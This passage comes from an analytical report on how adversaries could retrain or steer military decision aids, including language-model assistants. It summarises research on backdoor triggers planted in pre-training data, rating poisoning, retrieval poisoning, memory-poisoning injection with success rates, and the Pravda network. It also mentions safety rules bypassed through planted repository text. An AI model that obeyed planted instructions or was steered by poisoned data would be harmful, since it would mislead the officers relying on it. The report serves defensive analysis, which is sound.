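*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to this case. The attacker in their model plays a fixed number of rounds and may pass up an early gain to hide what type of attacker it is. The defender knows at the start how likely each type is and updates these probabilities after every attack. In their experiments, a defender that ignored the possibility of deception lost significantly more than one that allowed for it.

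An invented example shows why. Defenders think their neighbour is equally likely to be a prober, who never attacks, or a raider, who attacks on one flight in five. After five harmless flights, the probability that the neighbour is a raider has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent. The next flight then has a 4.9 per cent chance of being an attack, so under the costs given earlier, the defenders should stop responding. But a raider who knows this would fly harmlessly until they stopped. Defenders who allow for this should expect five harmless flights from either kind of neighbour, so the flights are not evidence of which kind they face, and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

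Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*, proved that a defender can still learn an attacker's preferences approximately if the attacker falsifies a small enough share of the data. For example, with five features, a 5 per cent chance of an attack on the least attractive target and a basic error of 10 per cent, their formula allows at most one false observation in 4,000, even with well-chosen features. A neighbour that controls all its own flights can easily falsify more than that.

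### Falsifying the reward

Some learners see only the result of the action they took. A jammer that tries one technique learns how well that technique worked but nothing about the others. The learner has to balance trying out options against sticking with the best one so far. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studied an attacker who sees each choice and its reward and can alter the reward before the learner receives it. To keep the learner choosing a poor option, the attacker leaves that option's rewards alone. When the learner tries another option, the attacker cuts the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the poor option's. The learner soon tries the alternatives only rarely, so the attacker rarely has to act.

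Jun and colleagues proved that this works against two widely used algorithms even if the attacker doesn't know the true average rewards. The total amount of falsification grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so misleading the learner for a million rounds takes roughly twice as much falsification as misleading it for a thousand.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) found an attack on one of the two algorithms that requires less manipulation. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) showed that every no-regret bandit algorithm is vulnerable. The no-regret guarantee doesn't protect the learner because the learner calculates its regret from the falsified rewards. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) showed that an attacker can also succeed by secretly changing which action the learner takes. Liu and Lai designed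 an algorithm that limits the damage, but its users have to know in advance the maximum amount of manipulation an attacker could carry out.

All these attackers interfere with the learner's data or actions, but the neighbour's harmless flights do not. The results are more relevant to the adaptive jammers described earlier, because the enemy radar crew produces the reward. The attack that needs little manipulation would require the crew to appear unaffected by jamming that works, which may be impossible if they can't see anything. Pretending to be blinded by a useless technique is easier, but it raises the reward of the poor option. Jun and colleagues point out that the attacker then has to act in almost every round, so the total manipulation grows in proportion to the length of the campaign.

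### Conditioning people

Military planners used harmless repetition to deceive people long before learning algorithms existed. US joint doctrine on deception includes conditioning an adversary to a pattern of behaviour to exploit its expectations later.

In early 1942 the Germans jammed British coastal radars, weakly at first and then gradually more strongly. R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence, wrote in his memoir *Most Secret War* that the operators had grown used to the interference. On 12 February three large German warships sailed up the English Channel in daylight, and the British were slow to realise what was happening. The jamming was only part of the reason. Radar faults on British patrol aircraft the night before had also helped the ships leave port unseen.

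The usual example of exercises conditioning a defender is the war of October 1973. Egypt repeatedly held manoeuvres near the Suez Canal and, by most accounts, called up and released reservists about twenty times that year. In May, Israel responded to signs of war with a costly partial mobilisation, and no attack came. At the start of October, Egypt announced another exercise. Until the last day, Israeli military intelligence judged war unlikely, and Israel began full mobilisation only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

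President Sadat claimed in his memoirs that the May crisis had been part of a deception. Historians disagree about this, and some believe that he planned to attack in May and postponed it. Sadat also had an obvious reason to portray a postponed attack as a deception.

Historians also doubt how much the exercises contributed to the surprise. Israeli intelligence officers believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. This belief, called "the Concept", came largely from secret reports on Egyptian thinking. It would have made an exercise seem the more likely explanation for Egypt's military buildup even if there had been no earlier exercises. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, blamed persistent belief in the Concept. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), puts much of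 the blame on the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, and a few of his colleagues. They had strong warnings, including the sudden evacuation of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria.

Simple counting also explains the failure poorly. A defender with no earlier record might use Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of an attack after *n* harmless events at 1/(*n* + 2). After 19 harmless call-ups, the estimate would fall below 5 per cent, the threshold for responding under the earlier assumptions. This fits Egypt's record of about twenty call-ups. But the war killed more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers. If missing the attack was 1,000 times as bad as mobilising again, Israel should have kept responding until it had seen 999 harmless call-ups.

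The false alarm in May may have mattered more for its effect on reputations, which a single alarm can have if it is expensive enough. Zeira had said then that war was unlikely, and he was right. Those who had wanted to mobilise had spent a lot of money on a war that didn't happen, which made it harder for them to overrule him in October.

### How operators respond to unreliable alarms

Laboratory experiments show this effect more clearly. In a 1995 study by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, people had to deal with alarms while doing another demanding task. About 90 per cent matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so if half the alarms were genuine, they responded to roughly half. The remaining 10 per cent responded to all of them or none.

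Matching works badly when a missed attack does much more harm than a response. Suppose each response counts as a loss of 1 and each missed attack as a loss of 20. If 10 of 100 incursions are attacks and the crew responds to 10 chosen at random, it stops one attack on average and misses nine, for a total loss of 190. Responding to every incursion would bring a loss of 100, and ignoring them all would bring a loss of 200. However, the alarms in such experiments are usually genuine more than one time in ten, and students in a laboratory have less at stake than a radar crew.

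People also overlook rare targets when no alarm is involved. In an experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. A long run of harmless flights similarly reduces the share of flights that are attacks.

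Experienced operators may cope better. In a 2009 study, Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined several hundred collision alerts from US air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no less likely to respond to genuine ones. Controllers watch the traffic themselves, so they can often judge whether an alert is genuine. An air-defence crew can do this only if it has some way besides the alert to tell whether the neighbour's aircraft will attack, and a harmless flight may look the same as an attack until the last minute.

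Tired crews may become more common. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that AI will help hiders and deceivers more than searchers. They expect states that know they might be deceived to become more vigilant, less certain and more worn out by staying ready.

### NORAD's radar filters

A single incursion can also make defenders more sensitive. In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon entered North American airspace, and a US fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. General Glen VanHerck, commander of the joint US-Canadian air-defence organisation NORAD, admitted that it had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons.

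VanHerck explained at a briefing on 12 February that radar operators set "velocity gates", which filter out slow objects so that birds and weather don't clutter the screens. A drifting balloon is slow enough to be filtered out too. After the Chinese balloon, NORAD adjusted the filters and began to see more objects. US fighters shot down three between 10 and 12 February, over Alaska, Yukon and Lake Huron. VanHerck said that people were also looking harder, so it is unclear how many of these objects NORAD would have found with the old settings.

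President Biden said a few days later that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. The missiles fired at them cost more than $400,000 each, and one missed. NORAD had accepted more false alarms in return for fewer missed detections.

NORAD's change to its settings made later balloons easier to detect, and nothing suggests that China sent its balloon to cause that change. But the episode shows that people can reset an air-defence threshold within days of an incursion, without retraining anything. They could raise it again just as quickly if there were too many extra alerts to handle. An adversary that wanted the threshold raised could release cheap balloons until the fighter crews were exhausted, although NORAD might instead find a better way to tell balloons apart.

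### When dismissals become training labels

A tired crew can also pass its habits on to the model. Suppose the air-defence aid raises 100 alerts in a month, 90 for harmless tracks and 10 for drones rehearsing an attack. A crew that matches its responses to these odds investigates 10 alerts and dismisses the other 90 unchecked. On average, it dismisses nine of the ten rehearsals.

If the software stores every dismissal as the label "harmless", the next model learns from nine rehearsals labelled wrongly and one labelled correctly. This introduces errors into genuine data. Clicking to silence an alert at three in the morning is much less careful than the hand-labelling that Barreno and colleagues had in mind.

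The retrained model scores such flights lower, so fewer of them exceed θ and the crew has less reason to investigate. If the software also logs every track that raised no alert as harmless, the rehearsals the model now misses become more examples of harmless flights. The neighbour could then fly less often, because each retraining would reinforce the error.

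## Can decision support built on language models be taught by an adversary?

It can in tests, where researchers have changed language models' answers and actions by planting text. This was easiest when the models looked up outside documents or kept a memory between sessions. There is much less evidence that an adversary can shift a model's judgement by publishing text and waiting for developers to train on it.

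A language model learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, and developers then turn it into an assistant that summarises reports and answers questions. Suppose the air-defence crew gets an assistant that can read foreign news and the unit's reports of past incursions. When a drone approaches the border, an officer asks the assistant whether this is likely to be another exercise, and the neighbour wants it to answer yes.

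The neighbour could influence the radar aid only by flying, but it can influence the assistant by writing text, which costs almost nothing. Text, unlike a radar track, can also contain instructions. Language models don't reliably separate the material they are reading from the instructions they should follow, so they may follow an instruction hidden in a document. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection.

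Such an assistant has four update paths that the radar aid lacks:

| Update path | Can an outsider reach it? | How long does the effect last? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Yes, by publishing text that developers collect, though their filters may remove it | Until the owners replace the model, unless later training weakens it |
| Fine-tuning on user ratings | Only by becoming a user or influencing the users | Until a later update reverses it or the owners replace the model |
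| Documents retrieved for a question | Yes, if the assistant searches the web or a collection that takes in outside text | As long as searches keep finding the document |
| Memory kept between sessions | Yes, if the assistant reads outside text and can save what it reads | Until someone deletes the entry and everything derived from it |

### Text collected before training

Developers pre-train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents it takes to affect the resulting model. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

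The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of all four sizes learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack didn't need more planted documents to work on it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

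That is consistent with the cap that Kloft and Laskov proved, under which a tiny share of the data moves a detector only a tiny distance. Harmless crossings pull the height detector's average back, whereas clean documents don't contain the trigger and so do little to correct what the model learns from the planted ones. The neighbour would lose this advantage if it wanted the assistant to treat incursions in general as exercises, because the planted documents would have to compete with everything else the model had read about incursions.

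Gibberish is also very different from a changed judgement, because a crew would notice if their assistant suddenly printed nonsense and would stop using it. Anthropic describes the experiment as a test of simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. The neighbour would also have to get the trigger into something the assistant read on the day of the attack, perhaps as an aircraft's call sign.

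Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers put the documents directly into the training data instead of posting them online for a developer to collect. ExecutiveGov's report that 250 documents posted online can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size" therefore goes beyond what the study tested.

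The same team came closer to changing a decision when it poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pre-training. A model that normally refused harmful requests learned to comply when a trigger followed the request. The number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But an outsider can rarely add examples to fine-tuning data, which developers write themselves or buy from contractors.

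One person may already have influenced a major model through public text. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025, that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was later trained on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and the reported effect was the removal of a restriction, not a change in how the model assesses evidence.

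### Ratings from users

Many chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad, and developers use these ratings to fine-tune later versions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with only an ordinary user's access. The attacker can't write the model's answers, but can prompt the model so that it sometimes gives a false one, and then mark that answer as good.

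The researchers simulated this with two small open models of about 7 billion parameters. In the main test, 200 of 2,000 ratings came from an attacker who wanted the model to treat an invented animal as real. The model chose the false statement in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in up to 65 per cent afterwards. With false financial news, adding 100 planted ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34 to 73 per cent.

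The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the same dose, it again denied that the animal existed. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, only 16 per cent of answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was an exception. With 200 planted ratings, 60 per cent of the model's answers contained the chosen flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already produce than to teach it a new claim. The crew's assistant can already answer "Probably another exercise", so planting that answer may be more like planting the code flaw than the false claim about the animal.

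The neighbour can't rate answers on a military network, but it could rate answers from the commercial version of the same model, if the vendor trains on public ratings, and hope that the effect reaches the armed forces with the next release. The neighbour's drone flights can also influence the crew's ratings. If the assistant says "probably another exercise" thirty times and the drone turns back each time, officers will accurately rate those answers as helpful. Fine-tuning on their ratings would then make the assistant more likely to give the same answer on the thirty-first flight.

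### When the model learns from its attacker

Developers who fine-tune a model periodically have time to inspect the ratings before training on them. They have much less time if the system updates during use, as Microsoft's Tay chatbot did in 2016, when users quickly taught it to write abuse. But fast updating could also help a defender keep up with an attacker.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system of the same name, short for "continual learning as a service". The system collects a model's conversations during use, trains the model on them in the background and loads the new parameters into the running model. The defender was Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had to follow a set of rules. The attacker, another model, wrote messages meant to make the defender break a rule. After each attempt, the attacker received the defender's reply and was told whether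 the attempt had worked.

The defender without updates followed its rules in 54.3 per cent of cases when the attacker had one attempt, 27.2 per cent when it had three and 16.1 per cent when it had five. Some of that drop would come from the extra attempts alone, but the attacker could also use the feedback to improve its next message.

Fallah and colleagues then let the defender train on 100 scenarios, in five batches of 20, while the attacker kept adapting. With the best training method, the defender's success rate against three attempts rose from 27.2 to 75.2 per cent. It averaged 61.2 per cent on batches it hadn't trained on yet, so it had learned more than how to stop the attacks it had already seen. The weakest training method still reached 43.9 per cent. Showing the model a record of earlier attacks, without changing its parameters, gave 24.1 per cent, slightly below the starting rate.

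Updating therefore helped the defender, but the attacker could not corrupt the feedback, because a separate program checked every reply against the rules and the defender trained on the results. An air-defence crew has no such program. When a drone turns back, nobody can check whether its flight was harmless or a rehearsal for an attack. If the system counted every drone that turned back as proof that "exercise" was the right answer, rapid updating would train it to fall for the neighbour's deception as efficiently as it trained the defender in the experiment.

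### Documents fetched for each question

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds the stored documents most similar to the question, and the model bases its answer on them. These documents can change the assistant's answer without any retraining.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack on this step. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds five texts to a collection of between 2.7 million and 8.8 million. The attack had high success rates with eight language models. *ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one planted document per question. In both cases, the attacker has to know roughly what someone will ask and be able to add text to the collection.

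A planted document has to be similar enough to the question for the search to return it, and convincing enough for the model to adopt its claim. Random characters can get a document returned but can't make it convincing, while ordinary disinformation can be convincing but has no effect if the search doesn't return it.

Five planted texts can be enough in a collection of 2.7 million because the model reads only the documents the software fetches for each question. If the software fetches five documents and all five are planted, the adversary controls everything the model reads about that question. The adversary can guess the question in advance, since an air-defence officer will want to know what an approaching drone is doing. The effect ends when someone removes the texts or when better documents push them out of the search results.

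### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to do this on the open web may be the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. Its sites publish huge numbers of articles but have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that the articles are meant mainly for search engines and AI models.

Audits of chatbots have produced different estimates of how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues published a study of four chatbots in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They found that only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable.

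The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard picked 15 false claims that the network had spread, and some of its prompts treated the claim as true or asked for an article promoting it. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cited the network mostly on subjects that few reliable sources had covered, which they called data voids. A minor incident on a quiet border could easily be a data void. If the neighbour's news sites ran twenty articles about a routine drone exercise and nobody else mentioned it, the crew's assistant would find mostly the neighbour's version.

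The audits are better evidence that chatbots retrieve the network's pages than that they were trained on them. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has most likely found it through a live search. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab also found chatbots citing the network's sites, according to ExecutiveGov. A false claim without a link could come from either search or training data. An auditor could tell which by switching off web search, or by asking about claims that the network invented after the model's training data ended. Without such a test, a high rate of repeated false claims is not evidence that the network has changed any model's parameters.

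If the effect comes from retrieval, a chatbot's operator can reduce it by excluding the network's sites from searches, but that won't remove copies on other sites. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) reports that the network's material has entered several language editions of Wikipedia. Developers may later collect it from there for training, or a chatbot may retrieve it, and a filter that accepts all Wikipedia pages would not prevent either.

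### Memory that outlasts the session

Some assistants save notes about their users and earlier tasks. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied an attacker who can't see or edit these notes and controls only a document the user asks the assistant to read. The document contains an instruction that leads the assistant to save a false note, such as a preference the user never expressed. The note may then influence a conversation weeks later, when the document is no longer present.

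For this to work, the assistant has to save the note, retrieve it later and act on it. GPT-5.5 saved false notes about preferences or beliefs in 99.8 per cent of tests. When a later question was related to the note, the software retrieved it 92 per cent of the time, and the model then followed it 54 per cent of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 50 per cent. Across the six models tested, the overall rate ranged from 41 to 74 per cent for related questions but was no more than 1 per cent for unrelated ones.

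False notes meant to make the assistant do something, such as send a file to the attacker, had overall success rates of 3 to 66 per cent on related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to fool and saved only 6.5 per cent of these notes. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each assistant saved the false note in 24 of the 25 cases.

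Companies have already tried something similar. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Each prompt instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were trying to advertise, and we can't tell from the count how many of the prompts worked.

A memory that already contains good information may be harder to poison. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that looks up hospital records and shares one memory among all its users. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make it return the wrong patient's data. The attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini when the memory started empty, but less than 7 per cent of the time when it started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

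Pulipaka and colleagues also mixed their false notes with harmless ones, and the software still retrieved the false ones more than 90 per cent of the time for related questions. This is compatible with Sunil and colleagues' result if harmless entries protect the assistant mainly when they concern the same subject. For the air-defence crew, a hundred reports about light aircraft might do little to counter a planted note about a new type of drone. Sunil and colleagues also used older, smaller models and a search that only compared spelling.

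Deleting the planted note may not end its influence. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a single poisoned observation in sequences of up to 60 tasks and tracked its effects in five different memory systems. All five were vulnerable, to very different degrees. In some cases the original note stayed in memory and kept resurfacing. In others, the assistant acted on the note and then saved a record of what it had done, which carried the false instruction into new entries. Tailoring the planted text to the memory system raised the attack's success by about 2 to 31 per cent.

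Defences have had mixed results. Pulipaka and colleagues added warnings to the assistants' standing instructions, which stopped almost all false notes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, the most refined version of these warnings cut the rate of false notes to 6.2 per cent, but an attacker who adapted to them raised it back to 64.6 per cent. Software that scanned documents before the assistant read them was good at finding the hidden instructions.

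### GenAI.mil, Maven and closed networks

The Department of War launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial language models. Vendors pre-train these models on data from the public web, and keeping the platform on a military network can't undo the effects of any poisoned data. The platform's first model was a government version of Google's Gemini, which the department promoted partly because it could check answers against Google Search. That should reduce invented answers, but it also gives anyone who can get a page into the search results a way to influence the model's output.

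An assistant on a closed network with no web search is much harder to reach, because the neighbour can't add documents directly to its collection or see its answers. Even so, analysts may bring in news reports, commercial data and social media posts. Intelligence work also requires reading what the enemy writes, so an assistant that summarises captured files and intercepted messages has to take in the enemy's text, however well the network is protected. The neighbour could leave a document where it expects the defenders to find it.

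Maven's exposure depends on details that aren't public. Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, sells software that connects language models to military data. If a model in Maven only turns an officer's question into a search of sensor records, planted articles can't affect it. If it also summarises open-source reporting or saves notes between sessions, the neighbour could influence it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that intelligence analysts might come to rely on systems that consistently underestimate an adversary. They think standard tests can detect a general political bias fairly easily, but those tests would probably miss a bias about one type of drone on one border.

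The neighbour would have trouble checking whether an attack had worked, but it could practise on the commercial version of the same model. What it learned might not carry over to the military version. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with the instructions and memory tools of a rival assistant, it saved far fewer false notes. A military version with its own tools could differ just as much.

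Replacing the model often, as the department plans, might remove a backdoor, but the next model would still read the same document collection and saved notes.

Scanners and warnings guard against hidden instructions or text from untrusted sources. The crew's own accurate reports of harmless flights contain neither, so these defences wouldn't stop the assistant from treating the next drone as one more exercise.

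## Has this happened to a deployed system, and would the victim know?

Outsiders have changed the behaviour of working civilian systems by feeding them data, and the owners usually found out because the results were embarrassing. The documented military cases instead involve either opponents who mapped an air defence, wore it down or drew its fire, or AI tools that made mistakes without an enemy's help. If an enemy had quietly retrained a military model, its owners might see nothing wrong until the attack.

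### Civilian systems that outsiders moved

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned partly from its conversations, and a group of users coordinated to send it abuse. Within a day it was posting abuse at other people, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the abuse was copied rather than learned, because Tay would repeat whatever users wrote after "repeat after me". Tay was an easy target because anyone could talk to it and immediately see the effect.

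Gmail's users can mark a message as spam or not spam, and their reports help train its filter. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on online abuse, wrote in 2018 that advanced spammers regularly reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Google had seen at least four large campaigns of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein called them attempts and gave no figure for how much the filter had changed. He recommended capping the share of the training data that any small group of users or internet addresses can supply.

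Antivirus companies have had a similar problem with VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and see which antivirus products flag it. The companies also use the uploaded files to update their products. In 2010 Kaspersky described an experiment in which it had declared ten harmless files malicious on the site. Within about ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them.

Someone has exploited this weakness in a real attack. In 2013, Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus software was blocking code for a printer. Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters in 2015 that his team took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of a legitimate file, so that the clean original resembled a known threat. The team later found thousands of files altered this way. Two former Kaspersky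 employees told Reuters that their company had used such files to sabotage rivals. Kaspersky denied it, and the matter was never settled publicly.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes a 2020 case in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual surge in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. An unknown person had used a tool to generate variants of one sample and had uploaded them in a short time. Many of the variants couldn't run, but several companies' products had begun to label them as ransomware.

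ATLAS also lists a case of pure mapping, in which the attack left the system unchanged. Proofpoint sells a filter that screens companies' email, and in 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that it wrote its numerical scores into the headers of messages. They collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter on them and used the copy to write emails that the real filter would rate as harmless. The company learned of the attack because the researchers made it public, which a malicious attacker would not have done.

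The table shows which of the five conditions for moving a system held in each case.

| Case | Outsiders could cause inputs | The system recorded them | They influenced an update | Outsiders saw the response | The change lasted until exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the repeated phrases | Yes, its posts were public | Yes, though it lasted less than a day |
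| Gmail, 2017–18 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, by mailing their own accounts | Unclear |
| Printer code, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by running the antivirus software | Yes, until customers complained |
| Ransomware variants, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on VirusTotal | No known attempt to exploit it |
| Proofpoint, 2019 | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes, as exact scores | Nothing changed |

In every case where the system clearly changed, people could see the effects. Tay insulted them, and the antivirus products flagged harmless files. False alarms annoy people, who then complain. The Gmail case is the only one where outsiders can't tell whether the attack worked. There, the spammers wanted the filter to miss things, and the neighbour wants the same from the air-defence aid. The public record is therefore probably skewed towards attacks that cause false alarms.

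Hershkovitz's primer for an Israeli security institute concludes that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical, but its four examples mix attacks with demonstrations. Tay and the Pravda network were attempts to influence real systems. The third example concerns LAION, a huge list of links to web images that developers use to train image models. Researchers showed in 2023 that for $60 they could have bought enough expired web addresses to control 0.01 per cent of one version, but they didn't plant anything harmful. The fourth was a laboratory study of a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and it affected no patients.

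### Probing air defences

Air forces have provoked each other's radars since radar came into use. During the Cold War, US "ferret" aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, so that air-defence crews would switch on their equipment and the aircraft could record the signals. By the US National Security Agency's count, opponents shot down more than 40 American reconnaissance aircraft between 1945 and 1977.

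The CIA found a way to probe Soviet air defenses without risking a pilot. Gene Poteat, an engineer who worked on the project, described it in the agency's journal in 1998. The system, Palladium, picked up a Soviet radar's pulses and sent them back after a carefully varied delay, which created a ghost aircraft on the operators' screens. The CIA could choose the ghost's speed and course, while a National Security Agency team listened to what the Soviet crews reported to one another.

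In one operation during the Cuban missile crisis, a ship near Key West made a false aircraft appear on radar, heading towards Havana. A submarine then surfaced and released balloons carrying metal spheres of several sizes into the false aircraft's path. The CIA wanted to know the smallest sphere that the missile crews would report, because an aircraft with a weaker radar echo than that could fly past unseen. When a Cuban fighter pilot chasing the false aircraft radioed that he had it in sight, the team switched it off.

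This was a search for a decision threshold, like the neighbour's drone flights. The Americans had better feedback than the neighbour has, because intercepted conversations showed what an operator saw even when no missile was launched. They learned more about the threshold without changing how sensitive the Soviet radars were.

Russia's decoys mostly serve to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. Since 2024 Russia has sent cheap foam and plywood drones, such as the Gerbera, alongside its armed Shaheds. Some carry a reflector that makes them look larger on radar. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that decoys made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine. A Ukrainian military intelligence official told Reuters in July 2024 that some decoys also carried a camera and a Ukrainian SIM card, and sent back pictures showing where mobile air-defence teams were.

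An interceptor fired at a decoy isn't available for the next Shahed, and a team that has given away its position may have to move. Neither changes how a detector scores the next track. A Gerbera's track could change a Ukrainian model only if it were used in an update, and that would help Russia only if a wrong label or a skewed mix of examples made the model less accurate. Mislabelling is less likely when there is wreckage, because someone can usually check it for a warhead. The risk would grow if the defenders trained a model to rank Gerberas as harmless and Russia then armed more of them.

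It can be hard to tell from outside whether a flight was a probe. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO fighters shot down a few. Many Western officials suspected a deliberate test. Russia denied having targets in Poland, and Belarus suggested that jamming had thrown the drones off course.

Probing can also make a defence more likely to shoot, just as the Chinese balloon of 2023 led NORAD to loosen its radar filters. In April 1983 US Navy aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils, north of Japan, and Moscow reprimanded the air-defence officers who had failed to stop them. On 1 September a South Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace in the same region, where an American reconnaissance plane had been flying that night. Soviet commanders took the airliner for a spy plane, and a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.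 Historians can't establish how much the reprimands contributed, but officers whose colleagues had just been punished for letting aircraft through had a strong reason not to let it happen again.

### Why silence is weak evidence

None of Hershkovitz's four cases involves a military system. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, names no past operation in his Articles of War piece arguing for covert data poisoning. A confirmed example of enemy data shifting a military model would have been an obvious one for both writers to lead with.

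The lack of public reports only slightly lowers the probability that such an attack has happened. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that some state has carried one out at 20 per cent, and the chance that the public would have found out if one had at 10 per cent. Hearing nothing should then lower the first estimate to about 18 per cent. The lack of reports would be much stronger evidence against an attack if such attacks were hard to hide.

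An attacker would have good reason to hide such an attack. Conti wants the United States to act under the law on covert action, which covers operations the government doesn't intend to acknowledge as its own. He favours small distortions that build up over time, and thinks the most reliable method would be using an engineer inside the rival's programme, whose work would be "nearly impossible to attribute". A state that succeeded would also want to save the advantage for a war, and announcing it would prompt the victim to retrain its system.

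The victim has reasons to stay quiet too, if it has discovered the manipulation at all. Admitting that an enemy had changed how its air-defence software behaves would show other enemies that this is possible and would alarm the allies who rely on the same software.

### Drift, faults and sabotage

Suppose the air-defence aid raised about 40 alerts a month for the neighbour's aircraft last year and now raises 25. Its operators couldn't tell why from the monthly count alone. The neighbour may have changed its patrol routes, an ageing radar receiver may be measuring weaker echoes, or the aid may have been retrained on planted flights in its latest update.

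The defenders could run last year's recorded tracks through the aid again. If the scores are the same, the model hasn't changed, and they should look at the radar or the neighbour's routes. If the scores are lower, the model has changed, but honest retraining also changes scores, so the test can't show whether anyone intended the shift.

A planted shift can also be small and still help the attacker. In the earlier invented example, θ rose from 0.70 to 0.80, so the aid now misses attacks that score between the two. In peacetime there are no real attacks to reveal the change, so the defenders would have to rely on exercises in which their own pilots imitate one.

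On the quiet border they fly 20 of those a year. Suppose the aid's miss rate on realistic attacks has risen from 5 to 15 per cent. The crews would then expect three misses a year instead of one. If they investigated whenever they counted three or more, they would investigate in about 8 per cent of years when nothing was wrong, and fail to investigate in 40 per cent of years after a real shift. Even that assumes their pilots fly something like the planned attack, which the neighbour has kept secret.

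Hershkovitz also describes dormant poisoning, in which a model behaves normally until a trigger or a particular situation sets off the planted behaviour. Exercises would reveal it only if they happened to contain the trigger. He considers current detection and forensic attribution methods weak and costly compared with the attacks.

An AI error that nearly caused a clash at sea shows how little evidence an investigator might have. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's reporting, an analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with open sources and got the cargo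 wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report.

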